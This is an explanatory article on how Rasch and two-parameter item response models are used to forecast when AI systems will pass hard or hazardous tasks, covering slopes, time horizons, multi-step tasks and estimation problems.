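# Rasch and two-parameter item models in forecasts of when AI crosses capability thresholds

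## Item models, ability scales and crossing dates

The Rasch model and the two-parameter logistic model are formulas for the probability that a test-taker passes a test question. Both come from item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for school examinations and psychological tests. They place test-takers and questions on one scale, and the probability of a pass rises from near zero when the test-taker is far below the question to near one when the test-taker is far above it. AI researchers use the same formulas, with AI models as the test-takers and benchmark tasks as the questions.

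Forecasters use the Rasch and two-parameter models to estimate when AI systems will become able to do dangerous things. They place AI systems on an ability scale, measure how fast new releases improve, and extrapolate that trend to the crossing date, when the pass rate on a set of tasks should reach a level fixed in advance. The two models can give different dates from the same test results because the Rasch model assumes that the chance of passing rises equally steeply with ability on every task, while the two-parameter model gives each task its own slope.

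Here, an item is one task or question that a grader marks pass or fail. A pass rate is the probability that a given AI model passes an item, or the average of that probability over a set of items.

The most important items here are hard hazardous tasks. A task is hazardous if the ability to do it would give someone a substantial means of causing harm, and hard if current AI models rarely or never pass it. A cyber example is breaking into a well-defended computer network from start to finish without human help. A biology example is guiding a person with no specialist training through laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen, including working out why a step failed. Crossing dates for these tasks are useful because many leading developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software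 Tasks*.

### Why raw pass rates extrapolate badly

Suppose the best AI model passes 0.7% of a set of hard tasks one year, 1.8% the next and 4.7% the year after. A straight line through the last two figures rises about three percentage points a year and reaches 50% about fifteen years later. The odds of passing, p/(1−p), however, grow by a factor of about 2.7 each year. If they keep growing at that rate, the pass rate reaches 12%, 27% and then 50% over the next three years.

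The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). On the logit scale, the three observed figures are −5, −4 and −3, rising by one unit a year, and 50% is 0. When the logit rises steadily, the pass rate barely changes near 0%, rises quickly in between, and barely changes again near 100%.

Switching to logits does not solve the problem at the extremes, because the data there are so thin. An AI model with a true pass rate of 0.7% will fail all of 50 such tasks about seven times in ten, and a much weaker AI model will usually get the same zero. The logit of zero is minus infinity, so a line cannot be fitted through it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for each extreme. OpenAI's early GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The later o1 and o3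 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense.

Researchers who fit item models often find that some items are too easy or too hard to distinguish between the AI models they test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) deals with the easy items by setting aside those that all three of its AI models answered correctly and measuring ability on the harder remainder. A more general response is to test AI models on items of many difficulties, so that some items are informative at every level of ability, and then to put the results on a common scale.

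### From a table of passes to a scale

The data form a table with a row for each AI model, a column for each item, and a pass or failure in each cell. Some cells may be empty. For example, one AI model might attempt only easy and medium items, passing nearly all the easy ones and half the medium ones. Another might attempt only medium and hard items, passing nearly all the medium ones and half the hard ones. Their results on the medium items, which both attempted, show that the second AI model is more able. Its results on the hard items then show how much harder those are than the medium ones, and so how the first AI model would probably have done on them.

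An item model does this for the whole table at once. It assigns each AI model a number for its ability, written θ, and each item a number for its difficulty, written b. The Rasch model turns the two into a pass rate as follows:

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ is the inverse of the logit, and it turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Under the Rasch model, the logit of the pass rate therefore equals ability minus difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the difference is 0 and the pass rate is 50%, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which an AI model passes it half the time.

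The two-parameter model adds a slope a, also known as discrimination, to each item:

p = σ(a(θ − b)).

The logit is now a(θ − b), so the slope is the number of logits that the item gains for each unit of ability. Difficulty keeps its meaning. Take an item of difficulty 2:

| Ability θ | Pass rate, Rasch model (slope 1) | Pass rate, two-parameter model with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2% |
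| 1 | 27% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 88% |

To fit either formula, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and (in the two-parameter model) slopes that make the observed table most probable. It calculates the table's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the cells. This assumes local independence, meaning that once an AI model's ability is known, its result on one item gives no further information about its result on another. This assumption is strong for benchmarks in which several items share a text or a piece of code.

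Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) followed the usual sequence in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They first fitted the two-parameter model to public results from 102 language models, one benchmark at a time. They then held the item parameters fixed and placed each new AI model on the scale using only its own passes and failures.

Ability on such a scale differs from the percentage of items passed. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations assume about capability, points out that two AI models with identical accuracy can receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different slopes. A three-parameter formula also gives each item a floor for lucky guesses, around 25% for a question with four options. Kwa and colleagues omit this floor because guessing hardly helps on most of their software tasks.

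Models with a separate slope for each item are older than the Rasch model. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, trace them to the American psychometrician Frederic Lord, who in 1952 described pass-rate curves with separate slopes and difficulties, based on the normal distribution. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his equal-slope model in 1960. In 1968, Allan Birnbaum published the logistic version of the two-parameter model, which is easier to compute than the normal version and is now in general use.

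Item response models have only recently been adopted in AI safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 AI models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same formula. In both, a "pass" is a safe response, so θ measures something closer to a disposition than a skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the fitted scale to work out what the benchmarks measure, audit individual AI models and shorten the tests. The reason given in both papers for preferring the two-parameter model is that safety items differ a good deal in slope. Neither paper is a forecast, and whether that reason applies to forecasts of dangerous capabilities is a separate question.

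### The unit of the scale

Some accounts define the Rasch model with a slope of exactly 1. This assumption is equivalent to that of the one-parameter model other accounts describe, in which all items share a slope fitted to the data.

If all items share a slope c, the pass rate is p = σ(c(θ − b)). Measuring ability and difficulty in new units, θ′ = cθ and b′ = cb, turns this into p = σ(θ′ − b′), which is the Rasch model with slope 1, and leaves every pass rate unchanged. For example, with c = 2, an AI model with ability 1.5 passes an item of difficulty 1 with probability σ(2 × 0.5), or 73%. In the new units, the ability is 3 and the difficulty is 2, and σ(3 − 2) is again 73%. A proof in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, absorbs a common slope into the scale in the same way. Crossing dates don't change either, because in this example the remaining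 distance and the yearly gain in ability both double.

The equivalence holds only if the unit of ability is free. Many analysts fix the unit by assuming that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they also set the common slope to 1, they fix the unit twice, which amounts to an assumption about how far apart the AI models are in ability.

The scale of the two-parameter model is also arbitrary, because multiplying every slope by some number and dividing every ability and difficulty by the same number leaves the fit unchanged. Ho and colleagues, whose formula has the same form, fix the scale by giving WinoGrande a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A slope is therefore meaningful only in relation to other slopes. For forecasting, the useful ratio is the relative slope, which is an item's slope divided by the average slope of the items that set the ability trend. The Rasch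 model fixes every relative slope at 1.

### The forecast in four steps

1. **Fit the items.** From the table of passes and failures, estimate a difficulty for each item and, in the two-parameter model, a slope.
2. **Place the AI models.** Estimate an ability for each AI model on the same scale. In practice software often does this together with the fitting of the items, but a newly released AI model can be added later with the item numbers held fixed.
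3. **Extend ability over time.** Plot ability against release date, usually for the AI models that were the best at their release, fit a trend and continue it.
4. **Convert back.** Put each future ability into the item formula to get a pass rate, average over the items if there are several, and find the date at which the result reaches the chosen level.

In the earlier series, suppose the hard item has difficulty 2 under the Rasch model, the best AI model has ability −1 today, and the frontier gains one unit a year. Today's pass rate is then σ(−3), or 4.7%. A 50% threshold requires an ability of 2, which the frontier reaches in three years. A 20% threshold has a logit of −1.39, so it requires an ability of 2 − 1.39 = 0.61, which the frontier reaches in about 1.6 years.

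Most arguments about AI forecasting concern step 3. There is little doubt that ability rises with release date. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between its capability measure and release date across 757 AI models, though, as the paper notes, almost any competent measure would pass that check. The shape of the rise is far less certain. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low a year later, probably because reasoning models had arrived in the meantime. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of results from the evaluation organisation METR, reports four trend shapes that fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

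The choice between the Rasch model and the two-parameter model affects steps 1 and 2, where it shapes the scale, and step 4, where it determines how quickly the pass rate rises with ability. Two forecasters who agree on every detail of the trend could therefore still disagree about the crossing date if they use different item models.

### Three quantities called slope

Published work on AI trends uses the word "slope" for at least three different things, apart from the slope of the trend line itself.

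| Slope | Logit of the pass rate or score | A larger slope means that |
|---|---|---|
| One per item (two-parameter model) | a(θ − b) | the item's pass rate rises faster as ability grows |
| One per benchmark (Ho and colleagues) | α(C − D), with C the ability of the AI model and D the difficulty of the benchmark | the average score on the benchmark rises faster as ability grows |
| One per AI model (Kwa and colleagues) | β(log h − log t), with t the human working time a task takes and h the time at which the AI model succeeds half the time | the AI model's pass rate falls faster as tasks get longer |

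The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Its method applies the two-parameter formula to average scores on whole benchmarks instead of responses to single items, so each benchmark has its own slope. This changes what the slope measures. The chance of a correct answer on an item with slope 2 and difficulty 0 rises from 50% to 88% as ability goes from 0 to 1. The expected score on a benchmark made of two items with that same slope, but with difficulties of −2 and 2, rises only from 50% to 56%. A benchmark can therefore have a shallow slope even when all its items are steep, so Ho and colleagues read the slope as a sign of how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks is spread. Scales built from average scores also need not agree closely with scales built from items. On five benchmarks with question-level records, *The Price of Intelligence*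 found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between its capability measure and abilities from a two-parameter model.

Kwa and colleagues, at METR, estimate time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability. In the table, h is the 50% horizon. They set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time that skilled people needed, rather than estimating it from passes and failures. Each AI model has its own slope, which describes how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the 50% horizon is two hours, a slope of 1 puts the 80% horizon at 30 minutes, and a slope of 0.5 puts it at seven and a half minutes. One reason they give for this design is that, with 16 AI models and 170 tasks, a slope for each AI model leaves far fewer numbers to estimate than a slope for each task.

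If all AI models shared a single β, METR's formula would be a Rasch model whose difficulties come from human working times. METR tried that version in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and it predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version with a separate slope for each AI model. Neither version gave each task its own slope, as the two-parameter model does, so the result doesn't support the Rasch model over the two-parameter model. METR lists separate task slopes as a reasonable change but one that was infeasible for that analysis.

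## How an item's slope sets the rise in its pass rate

Under the two-parameter model, p = σ(a(θ − b)), every unit of ability adds a to an item's logit. How much it adds to the pass rate depends on how high the pass rate already is. Differentiating the formula gives the gradient of the curve:

dp/dθ = a·p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at a pass rate of 50%, where it equals 1/4, so the gradient never exceeds a/4. If an item has a slope of 1, its pass rate rises at 25 percentage points per unit of ability when the pass rate is 50%, and at about 5 points per unit when it is 5%. A slope of 2 doubles both figures. In *Microstate Response Model*, Lee and Jo (2026) call the derivative of the logit the item's local discrimination, which equals a at every ability in the two-parameter model.

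The odds of a pass are p/(1 − p) = e^(a(θ − b)), so one more unit of ability multiplies them by e^a. That factor is 1.6 for a slope of 0.5, 2.7 for a slope of 1 and 7.4 for a slope of 2. While the pass rate is only a few per cent, it nearly equals the odds, so it grows by almost the same factor.

Suppose an AI model of ability 0 passes each of three tasks 5% of the time:

| Ability θ | Slope 0.8 | Slope 1 (Rasch model) | Slope 2 |
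|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 13% | 28% |
| 2 | 21% | 28% | 74% |
| 3 | 37% | 51% | 96% |

All three tasks start at the same 5% pass rate, but when an AI model's ability rises by two units, it passes the steepest task about three times in four and the shallowest about once in five. A forecaster who knows only today's pass rate therefore has to assume a slope or estimate one from data in which few AI models pass.

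### Why two-parameter curves cross

Under the Rasch model, the logits of two items differ by the gap between their difficulties at every ability level, so the odds of passing the easier item are always the same multiple of the odds of passing the harder one. The items' curves have the same shape, shifted sideways, and never cross. *Constant Latent Odds-Ratios Models and the Mantel-Haenszel Null Hypothesis* (Hessen, 2005) defines a family of item models by this constant odds ratio.

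The pass-rate curves of two items with different slopes always cross once, at the ability where a₁(θ − b₁) = a₂(θ − b₂). The curves for the items with slopes 0.8 and 2 in the table cross at ability 0. Below that point the steep item is harder, and an AI model of ability −1 is about three times as likely to pass the shallow one. Above it the shallow item is harder. The usual definition ranks the shallow item as more difficult because it reaches a 50% pass rate at an ability of 3.7, compared with 1.5 for the steep one, but this ranking is wrong for AI models with ability below 0.

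Many crossings make no practical difference. The curves of two items with slopes 1 and 1.2 and difficulties 0 and 3 cross at an ability of 18, where every AI model would pass both. A crossing matters to a forecast when it falls between the abilities of today's AI models and those of the models in the forecast, because the task with the lowest pass rate today may then be one of the first that AI models learn to pass.

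### What makes a slope steep or shallow

Suppose an attempt succeeds when ability θ plus a random disturbance exceeds the item's difficulty b. If the disturbance has a logistic distribution with scale s, the pass rate is σ((θ − b)/s), so the slope is 1/s. An item is therefore steep when the outcome depends on little besides ability. Lee and Jo likewise find that, in an item model whose noise varies with ability, the local slope is lower where the noise is greater.

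Some of the disturbance is random, such as a server crash or a grader accepting a wrong answer, and some is stable across attempts. For example, a laboratory question may depend on one obscure fact that a middling AI model happens to have learned and a stronger one has not. Each model's result is the same on every attempt, but the item still has a shallow slope across AI models because knowing the fact has little to do with general ability. Steep items tend to draw on many of the skills that the scale measures, so no single piece of luck or knowledge decides the result.

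It is not obvious from this whether hard hazardous tasks have steep or shallow slopes. A long intrusion into a computer network uses many general skills, which suggests a steep slope, but it can also fail because of a quirk in a single machine, which suggests a shallow one.

### Task length and the case for a common slope

The common slope is an unexplained assumption of the Rasch model. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton proposes a reason why tasks of different lengths might share a slope. Under the Bradley–Terry formula for contests, the odds that A beats B are A's strength divided by B's. Elo ratings in chess are, up to scaling, logarithms of such strengths.

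Hilton's starting point is that a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard subtask, and he takes the difficulty of the whole task to be that of its hardest part. Give each task a number n_T and each AI model a number n_M. Draw n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the AI model, all from the same distribution. The AI model succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. Any of the n_M + n_T draws is equally likely to be the largest overall, so

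p = n_M/(n_M + n_T) = σ(ln n_M − ln n_T).

This is the Rasch model, with ln n_M as ability and ln n_T as difficulty. If n_T is proportional to the time people need for the task, the logit falls by exactly 1 each time the natural log of that time rises by 1.

The game of random draws comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 AI players of the board game Hex and found that a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of games. The random draws give the same figure, since σ(ln 2) = 2/3. Jones said the match might be a coincidence.

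To test the prediction, Hilton ran METR's published code on its time-horizon data and converted the fitted slopes to natural logarithms. The slopes for 14 AI models range from 0.71 (GPT-2) to 1.13 (GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct) and average 0.86. This range is narrow given that the models' 50% horizons, on the same fits, run from about two seconds to about an hour. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to similar slopes, between about 0.8 and 1.

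Twelve of the 14 values are below 1. Hilton attributes this to noise in the task lengths, which flattens a fitted curve because some tasks recorded as long are really short, and some recorded as short are really long. METR found that AI models' occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial also flatten the curve, because a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the fitted curve became much steeper. The slope for people is even lower, at 0.56. It comes from pooled results, and pooling people of different ability also flattens a curve.

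These numbers are good evidence that AI models have similar slopes against task length. They are weaker evidence that tasks have similar slopes against ability, because each curve is fitted to all the tasks at once, and a mix of steep and shallow tasks could produce the same curve.

### The constant-hazard account

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) had offered a different explanation of the same data, in which an AI model has a fixed chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. Its pass rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where the half-life h is also its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the pass rate, and the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. This curve would arise if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

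The two accounts nearly agree around the middle of the curve, but they treat hard tasks very differently. Take a task with a pass rate of 5% and let the AI model's 50% horizon grow:

| 50% horizon, relative to today | Hilton's account (slope 1) | Ord's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% |
| 4 | 17% | 47% |
| 8 | 30% | 69% |

Each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of passing in Hilton's account, but replaces the pass rate with its square root in Ord's, which is a much larger gain when the pass rate is low. If ability is the logarithm of the horizon, the local slope in Ord's account is −ln p/(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This slope is 3.2 at a pass rate of 5%, 1.4 at 50% and 1.1 at 80%. Ord's constant hazard is therefore incompatible with both the Rasch and two-parameter models, which require the same local slope along the whole curve.

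Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the hazard probably declines instead of staying constant. Ord was persuaded by Hamilton (2026), which refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve adds a shape parameter, which is 1 for a constant hazard and less than 1 if the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The shape was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. A shape of 0.6 multiplies all the local slopes of the constant-hazard curve by 0.6, giving about 0.8 at a pass rate of 50% and 1.9 at 5%. The first figure is very close to Hilton's fitted values, and the second is more than twice as large.

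Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic curve for another seven, so neither shape is clearly the better fit. The two curves imply similar time horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but the horizons diverge outside that range. Forecasts for hard hazardous tasks start at success rates below 20%.

Hilton objects that a constant hazard leaves out AI models' ability to recover from small errors, and concedes that his own account leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Ord replies that it is odd to compare only the two largest draws. He suggests that an AI model should have to pass a series of challenges of varying difficulty, with the constant hazard as the special case in which all are equally hard.

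### A task with five steps

A small version of such a series shows where the changing slope comes from. Suppose a task has five independent steps, each with the pass rate of a Rasch item of difficulty b, and the AI model must succeed at all five. Its pass rate is

p = σ(θ − b)^5.

Write q for the pass rate on one step. The local slope of the whole task is 5(1 − q)/(1 − p), which gives:

| Pass rate on the whole task | Pass rate on each step | Local slope |
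|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 87% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 96% | 1.1 |

The local slope equals the average number of steps that go wrong in a failed attempt, assuming the AI model tries all five steps. At a pass rate of 5%, a typical failure involves two or three bad steps, and a gain in ability helps with all of them. At 80%, there is usually just one bad step, so the task behaves much like a single step. As the pass rate approaches zero, nearly every step fails and the slope approaches 5.

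A forecaster who sees only the 5% and applies either item model will go wrong, in opposite directions:

| Gain in ability | Five-step task | Rasch model (slope 1) | Two-parameter model (slope 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 27% | 13% | 37% |
| 2 | 59% | 28% | 86% |
| 3 | 82% | 51% | 99% |

The Rasch model predicts too slow a rise in the pass rate because it misses the steep start. The two-parameter model has the right slope at a 5% pass rate but keeps that slope at higher pass rates, where the real curve is less steep. A compromise slope fitted to the whole curve would do better on average, but estimating it requires results from AI models that already pass the task fairly often.

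Psychometricians have a formula for items of this kind. Samejima (2000), in *Logistic Positive Exponent Family of Models*, proposed raising the two-parameter formula to a power ξ:

p = σ(a(θ − b))^ξ.

Setting ξ = 1 gives the two-parameter model, and setting *a* = 1 and ξ = 5 gives the five-step task. Lee and Jo show that a whole-number exponent ξ corresponds exactly to a task in which all ξ steps must succeed. The local slope then falls from ξ·*a* at the bottom of the curve to *a* at the top.

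Bolt, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items*, tested the idea on 648 people taking an information technology certification exam. The exam showed answer options one at a time, and the test-taker had to accept or reject each. One wrong judgement failed the item. The computer placed the correct answer at random, so the number of steps, meaning options to judge, varied randomly between people on the same item. On items with one correct option, going from one step to four cut the pass rate from 64% to 31% and raised the correlation between the item and the total score from 0.22 to 0.40, so more steps made items both harder and steeper. Guessing probably explains part of the increase in steepness, since someone who knows nothing can easily judge one option correctly but will seldom get four right.

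Samejima's formula fitted these results better, and with fewer effective parameters, than a two-parameter model that gave each number of options its own slope and difficulty. On the same items, the exponent rose from an average of 0.6 with one option to 1.8 with four, so an analyst who knows the number of steps cannot simply use it as the exponent. Bolt and colleagues also found that the two-parameter model squeezed the top of the ability scale towards the middle. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) warns more generally that when analysts fit symmetric curves to asymmetric items, the error can end up in the ability scale or in the item parameters.

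An item can also have the opposite structure, where any one of five independent routes is enough for success. The curve is then a mirror image, with a local slope of about 1.0 at a pass rate of 5% and 2.4 at 95%. Real attacks and laboratory projects probably combine the two structures, with steps that must all succeed and several ways to complete each.

### Averages over sets of tasks

Evaluators usually report the average pass rate on a set of tasks. When the tasks differ in difficulty, that average rises more slowly than the pass rates on the individual tasks, as in the two-item benchmark described earlier.

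If all items have slope a and their difficulties follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average is close to a logistic curve with slope

a/√(1 + πa²s²/8).

If items all have a slope of 1 and their difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, their average pass rate follows a curve with a slope of about 0.62. This approximation is best around the middle of the curve, and at an average pass rate of 5% the local slope is nearer 0.8. Raising the pass rate from 5% to 50% takes 2.9 units of ability for a single item and about 4.4 for the average over the set.

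Pass rates also vary widely across items when the average is low. When the average over these items is 5%, the item of median difficulty has a pass rate of only 1.2%, while an item two standard deviations easier has a pass rate of 40%. The early rise in the average comes mostly from the easiest tasks. Because of this variation, the time horizon for a typical task differs from the time horizon for the average over tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies this distinction to METR's results.

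The formula also shows that the slope of an average curve reveals little about the slopes of its items. With the same spread of 2, doubling every item's slope from 1 to 2 raises the slope of the average only from 0.62 to 0.74. Even if every item jumped straight from 0% to 100%, the average curve would have a slope of only 0.80. Likewise, Hilton's fitted slopes, which averaged 0.86, would be about the same if every task had a slope of 2 and its difficulty typically differed from what its length suggests by a factor of about five in working time.

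There is some evidence that the uncertainty in the average success curve is mostly about which tasks an AI model can do, and much less about whether it will succeed on a given attempt. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at repeated runs, in which the same AI model attempts the same METR task several times. If every task of a given length had the pass rate that the average curve assigns to that length, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. Their Rasch-type model lets tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and averages over that variation to obtain the success curve.

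An AI model's runs on a task can all succeed or all fail even if the task's slope isn't steep, because the model might have consistent but idiosyncratic strengths, such as knowing an obscure fact. Nguyen and Fithian add a separate correlation between runs to allow for this. Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, also found differences between tasks that are hard to explain. He modeled the chance of completing a task as the product of the chances of completing each step, and fitted this to METR's data. This removed a pattern in the fit's errors shared by groups of AI models, but a similar pattern across groups of tasks remained.

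Averaging can reconcile Hilton's curve with Ord's. Ord noted in 2025 that if some tasks carry more risk per minute than others, their average will seem to have a falling hazard even when each task has a constant one. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any logistic curve in log task length with a slope of 1 or less is the average of some mixture of constant-hazard tasks. Thirteen of Hilton's 14 fitted slopes are in or very close to this range. So the individual tasks could all have Ord's steep start while their average looks like a Rasch curve.

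To study the single tasks behind the average, Zhao then used repeated runs, comparing how often two runs both succeed with how often one does. Zhao found no clear evidence for any AI model that the hazard falls during a task. For the five leading AI models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard, which would make single tasks steeper still. That finding depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. In METR's newer data, the finding disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

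## Estimating slopes for tasks that few AI models pass

The examples in the previous section assumed each item's slope was known. For real tasks, a forecaster has to estimate the slope from passes and failures, and there are few passes on hard, hazardous tasks.

### Tasks that no AI model has passed

If every AI model fails an item, the probability of those results is the product of the failure probabilities, 1 − σ(a(θ − b)), across the AI models. Raising the difficulty b brings every factor closer to 1, whatever the slope a, so the difficulty has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. The slope can't be estimated from these results either, because a very steep curve just above the strongest AI model fits them almost perfectly, and so does a shallow curve far beyond it. The next release may well pass the item if the curve is steep, but AI models will go on failing it for years if the curve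 is shallow and that far away.

The Rasch model has no finite best-fitting difficulty here either, but once the slope is fixed, the failures set a lower limit. Suppose the best AI model fails all of 50 attempts. With 95% confidence, its pass rate is below 5.8%, which is a logit of −2.8. The item's difficulty is therefore at least 2.8/a units above the model's ability, where a is the slope. That limit is 2.8 units for a slope of 1, 1.4 for a slope of 2 and 5.6 for a slope of 0.5.

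Analysts often drop items that few AI models pass before fitting an item model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every item on which all their AI models had the same result. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, removed questions with extremely low pass rates from part of their data. This is sensible for comparing today's AI models, but in a forecast of hazardous capabilities, the dropped items may be the ones whose crossing dates matter.

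### The ridge of slopes and difficulties

A few passes help less than one might expect. Suppose an AI model of ability θ passes an item 5% of the time. The logit of 5% is −2.94, so every pair of values that satisfies

a(b − θ) = 2.94

reproduces the pass rate exactly. Two such pairs are the items with slopes 0.8 and 2 from the previous section, whose difficulties are 3.7 and 1.5 units above the AI model. If one plots the likelihood over all slopes and difficulties, the pairs that fit form a long ridge of nearly equal height, and maximum likelihood picks a point on it for slight and often accidental reasons.

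Evaluators can find where on the ridge the item lies only from results at another level of ability. One unit lower, those two items have pass rates of 2.3% and 0.7%. To tell them apart with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual calculation for comparing two proportions requires an AI model at that lower level to attempt each task about 900 times. It would pass about 21 times on the shallow task and 6 times on the steep one. A forecaster who knew the 5% pass rate exactly, and only had to choose between these two slopes for one task, could use a few hundred attempts. That might be practical for a short question, but hardly for an intrusion that takes an AI agent many hours.

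The precision of an estimated slope depends more on the number of passes than on the number of attempts. For example, two AI models one unit of ability apart might each make 100 attempts at an item with a true slope of 1. If their pass rates are 5% and 1.9%, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 0.86, almost as large as the slope. If their pass rates are 50% and 27%, the standard error is 0.30.

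*Optimal Item Calibration for Computerized Achievement Tests* gives the best mix of test-takers for estimating an item's difficulty b and slope a together. Half should have ability b − 1.543/a and half b + 1.543/a, which correspond to pass rates of 18% and 82%. If an item has slope 1, today's best AI model passes it 5% of the time, and the frontier gains one unit of ability a year, the first model at the lower ability level arrives in 1.4 years and the first at the upper level in 4.5 years. The frontier's pass rate reaches 50% after 2.9 years, so half of the ideal data would arrive too late to help forecast that date.

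### Tasks that split the AI models perfectly

The opposite failure occurs when every AI model above some ability passes an item and every AI model below it fails. The maximum-likelihood slope is then infinite, because making the curve steeper always improves the fit by moving the predicted pass rates closer to 1 for the stronger models and 0 for the weaker ones.

A hard task that has only just been passed for the first time is especially prone to this. Suppose ten AI models, spaced half a unit apart in ability, each attempt an item once, and exactly one passes. Under the two-parameter model, the chance that the pass belongs to a particular AI model is proportional to e^(aθ), whatever the item's difficulty. If the abilities are known, the fitted slope depends only on which AI model passed:

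| AI model that passed | Fitted slope | Chance if the true slope is 1 | Chance if the true slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | infinite | 40% | 63% |
| Second | 1.7 | 24% | 23% |
| Third | 0.8 | 15% | 9% |
| Any of the other seven | 0.4 or less | 22% | 5% |

When only one AI model passes a task, the estimated slope is infinite if that model is the strongest, 0.8 if it is the third strongest, and negative if it is one of the weakest five. A negative slope implies that AI models get worse at the task as they improve at others.

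Psychometricians call items with extremely large estimated slopes Guttman items or Heywood cases. Verkuilen and Johnson (2024), in *A Definition of a Heywood Case in Item Response Theory*, note that the same problem, known as separation, occurs in logistic regression. They treat a slope above 5 as suspect when abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Such an item can also distort the ability scale, because an item's weight in an ability estimate rises with its slope. A single very steep item can largely determine the estimates for test-takers whose abilities are near its difficulty. A Rasch model is unlikely to produce a Heywood case, but it fits such an item badly.

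Runaway slopes probably affect some published results on hard benchmarks. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 29 AI models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Mean accuracy was 17%, or about five passes per question. The fitted slopes had a median of 1.49 and ranged from 0 to an imposed cap of 5. The paper treats the many high slopes as evidence that the benchmark separates strong AI models from weak ones. But with about five passes per question, some slopes are probably high only because of which models happened to pass.

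Restraining the slopes directly can stretch the scale of abilities and difficulties instead. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a two-parameter fit to 15 AI models included a penalty that pulled every slope towards 1. The slopes stayed modest, with a maximum of 1.7, but the fit never converged. Abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. Only the product a(θ − b) affects the pass rate, so spreading out abilities and difficulties can have the same effect as steeper slopes.

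### How many AI models a slope needs

The usual advice from educational testing is to have several hundred test-takers. *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* (König, Spoden and Frey, 2022) cites a recommendation of at least 500 for the two-parameter model, and *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* cites 200.

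Özdemir (2026), in *Estimability before accuracy*, simulated fewer test-takers on 20-item tests, with true slopes spread evenly between 1 and 2 and difficulties between −2 and 2. With 40 test-takers and no missing answers, the software reached a finite, converged solution less than half the time. When it did, the typical error in a slope was 1.29, and the largest estimated slope on a test averaged 5.8, although no true slope exceeded 2. With 200 test-takers, the typical error fell to 0.36.

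Slopes spread evenly between 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 0.29. An analyst who gave every item the average slope of 1.5 would therefore make smaller errors than one who estimated each slope from 200 test-takers, where the error was 0.36. This means the Rasch model can come closer to the true slopes even when those slopes differ. Özdemir's items were also of ordinary difficulty, so the errors would, if anything, be larger for tasks that nearly every AI model fails.

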